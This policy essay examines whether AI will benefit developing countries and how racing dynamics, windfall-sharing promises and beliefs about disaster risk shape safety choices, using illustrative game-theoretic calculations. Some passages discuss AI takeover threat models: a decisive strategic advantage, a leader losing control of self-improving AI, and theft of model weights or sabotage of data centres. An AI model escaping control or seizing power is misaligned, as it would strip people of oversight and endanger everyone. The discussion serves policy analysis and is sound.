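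When the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) refers to a century's development in a decade, the century is roughly the time a poor country takes to train enough doctors, agricultural advisers and capable officials. The phrase is not an income forecast. AI could provide some of that expertise much sooner, but the report concedes that firm evidence of AI speeding up growth is hard to find. It also expects productivity to rise much less in developing economies than in rich ones if developing economies keep using AI as little as they do now.

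Predictions of abundance come mostly from people who build AI. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per head to China's current level within a decade. That would be roughly an eightfold rise, or 23 per cent a year for ten years. Amodei presented this as a dream scenario. He was also writing about AI that outperforms Nobel prizewinners, whereas the IMF's figures seem to describe a tool that firms adopt at different speeds.

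If the IMF is closer to being right, the abundance argument is weak. A country that missed a 4 per cent gain would lose 0.017 points on the scale above, so being left behind would do little harm, but only because the gain itself was small.

### Whether the gains reach outsiders

The World Bank estimates that the steam engine reached lower-income countries about 80 years after rich ones, electricity after 40 and the internet after 20. ChatGPT spread much faster, and within six months of its launch middle-income countries supplied half of its traffic. But those countries have far more people than rich ones. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, against 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones, where most people did not use the internet at all.

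Falling costs help countries that adopt AI late. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, could match it, and the price of output at that level had fallen from about $20 to a few cents. A country two years behind the frontier could therefore have had the same capability for a fraction of what the leaders had paid.

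Some useful results don't require anything close to a frontier model. Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, costs about $5 per pupil, and in a randomised trial in Ghana it raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. In Kenya, women who used a Swahili text service for expectant mothers learned more and sought care more often than those who didn't. The service runs on an open-weight model that its makers adapted from one of Meta's.

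Other tools fail when used in new settings. One trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which screens for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' images because the clinic's lighting was different. The World Bank therefore expects developing countries to gain most by adapting models, rather than importing them unchanged or trying to build frontier ones.

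That advice depends on the leaders continuing to publish models worth adapting. The share of notable new models that are open has been declining since 2020, which the World Bank describes as a closing window. Small models also do worse at complex or open-ended tasks. If the large gains come from AI that can run a laboratory or design a factory, a country with a good Swahili text service but no access to the best systems would miss them.

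Some countries are gaining from AI by selling parts for it. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in October that the investment boom could raise growth in emerging Asian economies by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points (Khaleej Times, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). Forecasts for Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand have risen because they supply hardware, though none has a frontier programme. But this money comes from building AI rather than using it, and would stop if the investment stopped.

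The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF sees a widening gap between countries that benefit from AI and those it bypasses. AI can't explain all of the drop from 54 to 32, because there is also a war in the Middle East and oil is above $100 a barrel.

### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

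So far, being left behind has meant missing a gain. It could also mean losing income that a country already has.

Many countries that escaped poverty in the past half-century did so by making goods for export with cheap labour. Suppose that sewing a shirt costs $6 in wages in a rich country, and $1 in wages plus $1 in freight in a poor one. The work goes to the poor country. If a machine can then sew the shirt for $1.50 anywhere, the shirt costs $1.50 in the rich country, where the customers are. Made in the poor country, it costs $2 by hand or $2.50 by machine, including freight. The factory moves to the rich country unless wages in the poor country fall by half.

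Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in a 2021 paper on AI, globalisation and development strategy that automation could reverse much of what poor countries gained by joining the world economy. They add that new technologies may save on raw materials as well as labour, which would also hurt countries that export resources, and that winner-takes-most markets would send the profits to rich countries. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that companies in rich countries design machines to save the labour that is expensive there, and that these machines are poorly suited to countries with plenty of workers and few jobs.

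The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2 per cent of jobs meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. Low wages also give local employers less reason to automate.

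These figures are weak evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz's argument. They cover generative AI, which mostly does office work, and leave out the effect better robots might have on garment factories. They also count only existing jobs, so they miss the harm to a country that has yet to industrialise, where factories might never be built. Call centres and back-office firms, which employ many people in India and the Philippines, already face pressure. According to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era* (2026), the World Bank report also warns that AI could eventually eliminate many of the middle-class jobs through which people move up.

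Dependence on exported labour is the main reason a country might fall below today's income while the world gets richer. Such a country could start with a loss, whereas the abundance argument usually assumes a tenfold or hundredfold gain and is about how to divide it.

### People whom the system cannot see

A country could also do well on average while most of its people get nothing. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that in the short run, AI is more likely to shut many people in the Global South out of the economy than to replace them at work. If AI systems come to decide who gets loans, contracts and insurance, they will favour people whose identity, transactions and work they can check. A street trader who deals in cash has few records to check. If she is refused a loan, she can't expand into a business that keeps records, so she becomes even harder to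 assess. She might lose her place in the economy even if AI never learns to do her job.

Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures. In the best, expert advice is so cheap that it no longer matters where a person is born. In the worst, rich regions need neither the labour nor the markets of the South, which has only its land and minerals left to bargain with. They find the middle one most plausible, an intensified version of the present in which well-connected people in poor countries do well and informal workers slowly drop out. The paper is conceptual and contains no estimates, so it can't show how many people this might affect. Cheap AI might just as well help informal workers, for example by helping a trader keep accounts.

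Still, it gives a reason to distrust national averages. If one person in ten became 91 times richer and everybody else stayed where they were, a country's average income could rise tenfold. That is a gain of one point on the logarithmic scale, but the average of each person's gain on that scale would be only about 0.2. A government that negotiates a large share for the country may therefore obtain much less for its people than the headline figure implies.

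### Whether rank matters

Relative position matters whenever countries compete for something AI can't make more of. Land is the obvious example, and some minerals, foods and fuels may behave in the same way. Suppose people everywhere spend a fifth of their income on such goods, and the world becomes a hundred times richer. The price of the scarce goods rises a hundredfold relative to everything else. A country whose income merely doubles can then buy twice as much of most things but only a fiftieth of the scarce ones. On the logarithmic scale it ends up worse off, as if it had lost a fifth of its income at the old prices. It would have to become two and a half times richer just to stand still. (A country that owns the scarce mineral would of course be delighted.)

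The greater fear is domination. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to take over the world a "decisive strategic advantage." If the first country to build AI that matches people at every mental task gains that advantage, it could subjugate the others permanently. Ten times the income wouldn't make up for this, because the dominant country could take it away.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring this much power. AI improves in steps, and a system that could overwhelm a rival with today's technology might not overwhelm one that is a single step behind. The winner might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Such a lead is hard to build if each improvement takes more resources than the last, and a follower can train models on the leader's outputs or steal the weights. AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a five-level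 security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A state that feared subjection might also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them.

The obvious reply is that AI may soon improve itself so fast that no one can catch up with the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate the others. They admit that none of this is conclusive. For instance, better security could stop theft, and improvements in how models learn could produce a large lead.

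If they are right, losing is much less frightening, because the other countries together could resist the winner and might catch up in time. Oddly, their own scoring of a two-player race hardly reflects this. A player that holds back while the other races gets 0, and each gets 1 if both race. Because of their doubts about domination, they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, but they leave the score for holding back alone at 0. If that score rose above 1, a player would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. They take no position on that case.

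Most of these safeguards are also available only to powerful countries. China may be able to steal an American model, run it and threaten a data centre, but Zambia can't. A balance between two leaders could protect each from the other and still leave both free to pressure other countries, as rival great powers often have. Even if world domination is unlikely, a country could still be dominated on a smaller scale if its hospitals and tax office run on a foreign system that the owner can switch off. Having several suppliers would reduce that risk more than a balance of power would.

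### How much added risk a better share is worth

A government that weighs a demand has to set what it might gain against any extra chance of disaster. A short calculation, offered as an illustration, shows how much extra risk a given gain could justify. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance of disaster that exists anyway.
- u₀ is the value of a safe future for the country if it doesn't make the demand, and u₁ is the value if it does.
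- L is how bad a disaster is, so a disaster counts as −L.
- q is the chance of disaster that the demand adds.

Without the demand, the country can expect (1 − p)u₀ − pL. With it, the country can expect (1 − p − q)u₁ − (p + q)L. The two are equal when

q = (1 − p)(u₁ − u₀)/(u₁ + L)

The largest added risk the country could accept is the improvement, multiplied by the chance that people survive to enjoy it, divided by what they would lose in a disaster. That loss is the good future they would otherwise have had plus the harm itself.

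Here value is the logarithm of income relative to today's, p is 0.1 and L is 10. A country that expects ten times today's income, but could get thirty times by making the demand, could accept about 3.7 extra percentage points of risk. A country that expects to fall to a third of today's income, but could get ten times today's income by making the demand, could accept about 12 extra points. The abundance argument is therefore weaker for countries that might lose their exports and get nothing in return than for countries that will do well anyway.

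Much depends on L, which is hard to picture on a scale of income. One way to choose it is to ask what chance of disaster a person would accept in exchange for ten times today's income if there were no disaster. That chance is 1/(1 + L), so L is 10 for someone who would accept a one-in-eleven chance.

| L | Risk accepted for tenfold income | Added risk, from tenfold to thirtyfold (percentage points) | Added risk, from a third to tenfold (percentage points) |
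|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 6 | 6.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 30 | 1 in 31 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 0.043 | 0.13 |

An L of 10 looks recklessly low for a disaster that kills everyone. Few people would accept a one-in-eleven chance of losing their family for any salary, and those who also care about future generations would want a much higher L. At an L of 100, even the country that faces ruin could accept only 1.3 points of risk. In every row, the poorer prospect justifies about three times as much risk as the better one, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than any single figure.

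The size of the gain matters just as much. With L back at 10 and the IMF's figures for sub-Saharan Africa, 0.4 per cent and 4 per cent, the acceptable added risk is 0.14 percentage points, or about one chance in 700. Most of that gain comes from electricity and internet access, so a country could get most of it without adding any risk.

Fear of domination, by contrast, increases the risk that a demand can justify. If a government thinks that losing would be half as bad as disaster, u₀ is −5, and a demand that promised tenfold income instead would justify 49 points of added risk. This may be why people who believe in a decisive advantage are willing to race despite the danger, and why the evidence for such an advantage deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

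The formula treats the better share as certain once disaster is avoided. But a frontier programme might well fail, and it could add to the danger even if it did. If it had a one in four chance of lifting the country from a third of today's income to ten times today's income, the acceptable risk would fall from 12 points to 3.4. The acceptable risk also falls when the existing risk is higher, because people are less likely to live to enjoy what they gain. With p at 0.5, it falls from 12 points to 6.7.

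Some demands may not add risk. If a trusted promise to share lowers the risk, q is negative and any improvement is worth having.

### Who bears the risk

The calculation includes only the country making the demand, although a disaster would hit everyone. Suppose that country has 1 per cent of the world's people, and everyone else can expect their income to rise tenfold if all goes well. If each person counts equally, the acceptable added risk for the country that would otherwise fall to a third of today's income drops from 12 percentage points to 0.12, because nearly all the people facing the extra risk would gain nothing from it.

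A joint demand looks better by this standard. Daily Sabah reports that low-income and developing countries have 6.8 billion people, or about 83 per cent of humanity (the count probably includes China). If a demand raised all these people's incomes from a third of today's level to ten times today's level, it could justify about 10 percentage points of risk, even with everyone counted. No demand in 2026 came with a promise of anything like that.

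The countries that already build frontier AI have the same problem on a larger scale. They expose the rest of the world to whatever risk exists now, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* objects that people in the countries supposed to benefit have no say in which risks are acceptable. The calculation can estimate how much income would make up for the risk. If frontier development creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and L is 10, a country that would otherwise have stayed at today's income needs about thirteen times that income in the safe case to break even. If the chance is 1 per cent, it needs about a quarter more than today's income. With an L of 100 and a 10 per cent chance, no imaginable income would be enough.

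That supports the claim of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn that outsiders are owed something for the danger they face, but it doesn't follow that a country may add to the danger to get what it is owed. Its neighbours haven't agreed to the extra risk, just as it never agreed to the original one, and its own citizens may not have agreed either. If the well-connected take most of the gain, as Lechuga López and Lara expect, the ministers who decide on a demand may be among those who would gain most from it, while a farmer with no electricity faces the same disaster for a much smaller gain.

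## How a promise to share changes the race

A promise to share the winnings should make competitors more careful, because losing to a rival becomes less bad. But that depends on how much the winner promises, who gets the money, and whether the other competitors believe the promise.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that, well before anyone is close to winning the race, AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profit. It suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1 per cent of world output. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts that output at $118 trillion in 2025, so a windfall would start at about $1.2 trillion a year.

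A shorter paper of the same name by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) has a provisional schedule, which works like income tax brackets.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Fraction donated of the profit in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It gives 1 per cent of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. It therefore donates about $488 billion that year.

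The promise is cheap when the company makes it. If a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and would then pay $488 billion a year for ever, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million. That is about 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law allows the clause because of this low expected cost, since courts judge a decision by how it looked at the time. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked like reasonable pay and later brought him over $5.3 billion.

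But the promise gets more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely. At a 20 per cent chance, the same promise would cost about $13 billion. A company that now expects to build extremely powerful AI within a few years has much more to lose by signing than it did in 2019.

A tax on the winner could raise the same money, and the proposal acknowledges that this might be better. But governments mostly spend taxes on their own citizens, while a contract needs only the company's consent and can send money abroad. That is probably the clause's main attraction for a country with no AI company to tax.

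*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. The paper doesn't settle on a mechanism. A Windfall Clause could meet part of this claim, and the race model suggests that companies might also have a selfish reason to sign one.

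### Why sharing makes competitors safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and a second number, d, measures how much the competitors dislike the causes that receive it. When d = 0, a competitor is as happy for the money to go to those causes as to get it, and when d = 1, it values the donation no more than a disaster.

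After a safe win, the payoffs are as follows.

- The winner keeps 1 − τ and values the donated part at τ(1 − d), so it gets 1 − τd in total.
- Each loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part the winner keeps and τ(1 − d) from the donation.

The gap between winning and losing is therefore e(1 − τ). Dividing this by the value of winning gives the effective enmity:

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Competitors choose the same levels of safety as they would in a race with no clause and this lower enmity.

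For example, if e = 1, d = 0.2 and the winner gives away half, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 and a loser's rises from 0 to 0.4. Effective enmity is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A competitor now gains less by overtaking its rival. If it overtakes carelessly and causes a disaster, it also loses the 0.4 it would have received had the rival won safely.

The causes matter as much as the amount. If d = 1, the formula reduces to e for any τ, so even a very generous promise does not improve safety.

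### Who signs, and who stays

A prize is worthless after a disaster, so a company can gain by promising to give its prize away if the promise makes a disaster less likely. Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better with such a clause than without one. In their main example, with two competitors, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, companies would rather promise the entire prize than nothing, provided that d is no more than about 0.4.

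The limit on d equals 1 minus the payoff that a company expects without a clause. A more dangerous race lowers that payoff, so companies more readily accept causes they don't much like. By this formula, the limit in the same example is 0.42 with two competitors, 0.54 with three and 0.67 with five. With three or more, companies would sign even if they slightly preferred a rival's victory to the donation. Higher enmity and a lower μ also raise the limit.

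Bova and colleagues advise against making the race more dangerous in order to frighten the leaders into sharing, which a government might otherwise try to do by starting a frontier programme. If the negotiations failed or produced only a weak clause, everybody could be left worse off than before.

They also consider a clause that companies sign late, once everyone can see who is ahead. In the earlier example, the leader's lead of 0.4 at e = 1 allows it a safety of only 0.4. If d = 0.2, promising about 65 per cent of the prize lets it take every precaution. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the runner-up's from 0 to 0.52. In general, the smallest promise that brings full safety is (1 − s)/(1 − ds), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. This is also the best promise for the leader, as long as d isn't too high.

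If a strong newcomer enters, the leader has to promise a larger share to secure this agreement. If the newcomer cuts the lead to 0.1, that share is about 92 per cent.

When d is above 0.5, a small promise can be worse for the leader than none, because the leader gives up more than the added safety is worth. If d is 0.6, this leader gains only if it promises at least 56 per cent. Starting with a token clause and hoping to strengthen it later may therefore be a mistake.

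Because late clauses are usually attractive, Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that signed early would rarely want to leave when they learned their positions. The leader might try to weaken a strong clause, but it would usually prefer the original to no clause. An exception is a leader so far ahead that it could take every precaution without a clause. The clause wouldn't make this leader any safer, so it would rather not be bound by one unless d is zero. Unfortunately, this leader is also the competitor most likely to have a windfall to share.

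### More competitors or more sharing

Sharing lowers enmity, so it can offset the risk added by an extra competitor. The table below illustrates this with μ = 1, e = 1 and d = 0.2, for teams that know nothing about anyone's strength. The last two columns show how much of the prize the winner must share to hold the risk of disaster at 0.50 or reduce it to zero.

| Teams | Risk if nothing shared | Risk if half shared | Share for a risk of 0.50 | Share for no risk |
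|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

One team can join the first two without raising the risk if the winner shares about 38 per cent, and three can join if the winner shares about 65 per cent.

If half the prize goes to countries that stay out of the race, two teams remain and the risk falls from 0.50 to 0.10. If the agreement also gives one of those countries the means to compete, a third team enters and the risk falls only to 0.40, which cancels three quarters of the improvement. Promising outsiders money lowers rivalry without adding a competitor, but giving them frontier capability may add one.

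People often use the same name for both. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) uses "benefit sharing" for international efforts to widen access to AI's benefits, which could include either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list releasing models as one way to spread the gains. A released model might not help a newcomer reach the frontier at all, or it might save the newcomer years of work, so a country has to judge each transfer by what it lets the recipient do. Money carries some of the same risk, since a government could spend it on a frontier programme.

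It is also hard to get a large enough share. Under the schedule in the Windfall Clause paper, a company that earned $5 trillion would give away about 10 per cent of its profit. With two teams, that share lowers the risk only from 0.50 to 0.46. A winner would have to earn about 28 per cent of world output before its overall donation reached 38 per cent, and the donation would never reach 65 per cent. But O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth and ease the loss of jobs, and their numbers were a first attempt.

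Profit may also be only part of the prize. A state that wants military or political dominance can't donate that dominance to a charity, and might not want to. If such power makes up half the value of winning, a promise of half the profits shares only a quarter of the prize. Two teams then run a risk of 0.37 instead of 0.10. On the other hand, the model doesn't account for extra income being worth less the more a winner already has, so a winner may give up less by sharing than the model implies.

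### Why a winner would keep its word

Bova and colleagues ask whether companies would stay in a clause during the race, while it still protects them from disaster. Once a company has won safely, that danger has passed, and it gets 1 − τd if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. With half the prize promised and d = 0.2, it gets 0.9 if it pays. The temptation not to pay is small here because the winner values the causes almost as much as its own profits. That may be true of some founders but is harder to believe of their shareholders.

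Competitors can foresee that the winner might break the promise. Suppose they all put the chance that the winner keeps it at 50 per cent. A promise of half the prize then has the same effect as a trusted promise of a quarter, so two teams run a risk of 0.37 and three run a risk of 0.58. Three teams would have to put that chance at about 77 per cent to be no more dangerous than two teams that share nothing. If nobody believes the promise before the race, enmity does not fall at all, even if the winner later keeps it in full.

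One partial answer is an assurance contract, in which each company's promise binds only if every other company makes it too. With an ordinary promise, a company could refuse to sign, keep the whole prize if it won, and still benefit from the donation if a signatory won. Under an assurance contract, one refusal means that no company is bound, so a company that prefers a shared prize to a dangerous race has a reason to sign. Anthropic seems to take a similar position on slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that slowing down has to be industry-wide and that Anthropic will not do it alone.

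The weakness of the arrangement is that one holdout, in any country, can stop it. A competitor that enters later is also a holdout until it signs, so a government that starts a frontier programme could reduce the harm by joining on the first day. In the illustration, three teams run a risk of 0.40 if they all promise half and 0.67 if the clause fails.

A one-sided promise is still worth something, though it mostly affects the other side. If only A promises half, B would get 0.4 from a safe win by A and has less reason to hurry. A would still get nothing if B won, so A's own incentives stay the same. (B's effective enmity is 0.6 and A's is still 1.)

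An assurance contract gets competitors to sign, but it can't make the winner pay. Courts would normally do that, but two legal analyses of the clause doubt that they could. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that the other party would lack a satisfactory remedy if the developer broke the contract. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that the usual common-law calculation of damages is unlikely to compensate for the loss. A court might, for instance, value the promise at what it was worth when the company made it. In the extreme case, the company in the 2060 example could escape a debt of $488 billion a year with a single payment of something like $650 million.

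A winner would also have a strong incentive to look for loopholes, because even a $100 billion legal bill would save it money if it cancelled one year's payment. Drafters could require the company to pay the legal costs of anyone who sues to enforce the clause. They could also turn the obligation into securities, so that investors would have a financial reason to enforce it. These measures help only while the winner obeys courts. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money might be able to disrupt the proceedings, and no court would have authority over a state that won the race. Their model covers companies, and they leave clauses that cross borders or include other kinds of competitors to future research.

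Receiving a stake before the race ends is probably safer than waiting until afterward. A developer that hands shares to an independent owner today has less to withhold later, and would have to take back property to break its promise. It could still weaken the recipient's stake by issuing new shares or moving the valuable work to another company.

### What the companies have promised so far

OpenAI made the promise that came closest to the Windfall Clause. Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* explains that OpenAI's first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit that owned the company. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, removing the cap and giving the nonprofit an ordinary stake, which the company valued at $130 billion at the time. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, had said in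 *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would let the company raise the capital it needed.

The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, and an ordinary stake is valuable even if no windfall ever comes. But the promise about extreme profits lasted only until it got in the way of raising money, years before there were any extreme profits to share. This is a bad sign for similar promises.

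The nonprofit has spent much less than its stake is worth. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, promised in March to give $1 billion within a year. It had earlier committed $25 billion without a timetable. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million.

Anthropic's promise grows with the company, as a Windfall Clause would. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. If it did so every time, the fund would hold about 15 per cent after a tenfold rise and 27 per cent after a hundredfold one. The fund and earlier pledges by founders and employees would together commit about a fifth of the company's shares to public purposes from the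 start. If every competitor promised a fifth and everyone believed it, the risk with two teams in the illustration would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

There are several reasons not to believe the promise fully yet. The founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares are non-binding, as Mint notes. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas the Windfall Clause would make the recipient a separate party to the contract, with a right to the money. The board has discretion over the top-ups. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This offers some protection, although the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was "more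 of an intention" than an act (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

Anthropic went public on 19 November at an expected $83 a share (Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*). At that price, the fund's roughly 847 million shares would be worth about $70 billion. That is a large sum for a charity, but divided among the 6.8 billion people in low-income and developing countries, it would be a one-time payment of only about $10 each.

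Anthropic hasn't promised the Global South a share. Its announcement mentions nonprofits and "specific populations", and its main example is workers who lose out to AI. But its president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to help people around the world share in the prosperity. Elon Musk was more specific about who would benefit. The day after Anthropic's announcement, he said he would give SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" next year. *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the shares' value at close to $11 billion and notes that he gave no details. Direct gifts of shares would at least transfer ownership before anyone wins the AI race.

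If an American developer promises shares to American children, that gives a Chinese rival little reason to slow down. For the Chinese developer, d is probably close to 1, so its enmity would hardly change even if it trusted the promise completely. Money for developing countries might calm the race more, because the United States and China could each see it as going to someone other than their rival. But China is already courting these governments, and Washington might suspect it of using the money to buy their votes at the UN, just as Beijing might suspect the United States.

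## How beliefs about the danger change the right choice

A promise to share works by making defeat less painful. But a competitor deciding whether to cut corners must also judge how bad a disaster would be, and competitors may disagree about that. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues cannot represent this disagreement because it assigns a disaster a value of 0, no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If a disaster can be worse than defeat, some competitors have good reason to hold back, but one that underrates the danger can end a pause the others would have kept.

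### A choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause and take every precaution. What it should do depends on four quantities.

- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
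- W is the winner's advantage, which is enmity under another name. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- C is the cost of lost control. A disaster is worth −C to both states.
- σ measures uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so in practice it works like luck.

A state that wins after racing has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so it causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, while a state that wins after pausing never causes one.

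If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp((1 − s)/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. If the states are equal, racing alone therefore raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 81.8 per cent, and pausing alone lowers it to 18.2 per cent.

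Now take two equal states with W = 1, and suppose that the rival pauses. By racing, a state wins another 31.8 races in every hundred, and each is worth 1 more than a safe loss. But all 81.8 of its wins now carry a 15 per cent chance of turning a gain of 1 into a loss of C. Pausing is better if

0.818 × 0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.318

which means that C must be at least 1.6.

If the rival races, pausing costs the state those 31.8 wins. The rival's victories are exactly as dangerous as its own would have been, so in those races C makes no difference, and the state simply loses the prize in the 85 per cent of cases that would have ended well. It gains safety only in the 18.2 races that it still wins. Pausing is better if

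0.182 × 0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.318 × 0.85

which requires a C of at least 8.9.

In general, if P is a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, the two thresholds are

- if the rival pauses, C ≥ W(1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- if the rival races, C ≥ sW(exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

With W = 1, a state would accept up to a 1/(1 + C) chance of disaster in order to win instead of losing safely. That is about 38 per cent at the lower threshold and 10 per cent at the higher one. Someone who thinks a disaster would kill everyone would presumably accept far less than either.

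### Four situations

Whether the states race or pause depends on where C falls among the four thresholds, two for each state. Roussel and colleagues name the possible situations as follows.

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so either outcome can last.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
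- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

As an illustration, the table gives the ranges of C calculated from their formulas, again with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1.

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
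| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

With a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever value it assigns to C. It wins 95 per cent of the time if both pause and 82 per cent if only the laggard races, so racing would gain it too little to justify the 15 per cent risk. The laggard has much more to gain from racing and pauses only if it estimates C at 3.9 or more.

### A contender that underrates the danger

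Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. But each state's thresholds depend only on its own C, so the formulas can also be used to work out what a state with mistaken beliefs would do.

A laggard that underestimates C can leave everyone worse off, including itself. Suppose that C is 5, but a laggard 0.3 behind thinks it is 1. If both states pause, the laggard's expectation is 0.047, which is its chance of a safe win. It believes that racing would raise this to 0.128, so it races against a frontrunner that is willing to pause. Racing actually lowers the laggard's expectation to 0.018 and the frontrunner's from 0.95 to 0.68. It also raises the rest of the world's chance of disaster from zero to 2.7 per cent.

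The same mistake does far more damage between equals. A state that correctly puts C at 5 will pause only if its rival does, so if the rival misjudges the danger and races, it races too. The chance of disaster then rises from 0 to 15 per cent, and each state's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about −0.33.

A smaller winner's advantage can make up for the mistake. At W = 0.3, when a safe loser gets 70 per cent of what the winner gets, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.9 to about 0.5. A laggard that believes C is 1 then pauses, as it would at any W up to about 0.4. So the leaders don't have to convince a sceptical government that AI is dangerous if they can credibly offer it about 60 per cent of the winner's payoff, which is far more than any developer has promised.

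A government can also underrate the danger by thinking a disaster unlikely. Suppose the laggard gains as much speed from racing but believes the chance of disaster is 5 per cent instead of 15. It then matches a pause only if C is at least 13.8. A minister who agrees that losing control of AI would be terrible may therefore still choose to race. Someone trying to change the minister's mind should first find out whether the choice rests on a belief about how bad a disaster would be or how likely it is.

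Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a pause, but they infer this from Armstrong and colleagues' result and haven't proved it for their own model. A simple, illustrative extension supports them. Adding a third equal state raises the threshold for matching a pause from 1.6 to 2.5, and the threshold for pausing while the others race from 8.9 to 12.2. With five equal states, the thresholds are 3.1 and 14.8. A contender far behind matters much less. At a gap of 0.6 from a paused frontrunner, a racing laggard wins about 1 per cent of the time and adds only 0.16 percentage points of risk.

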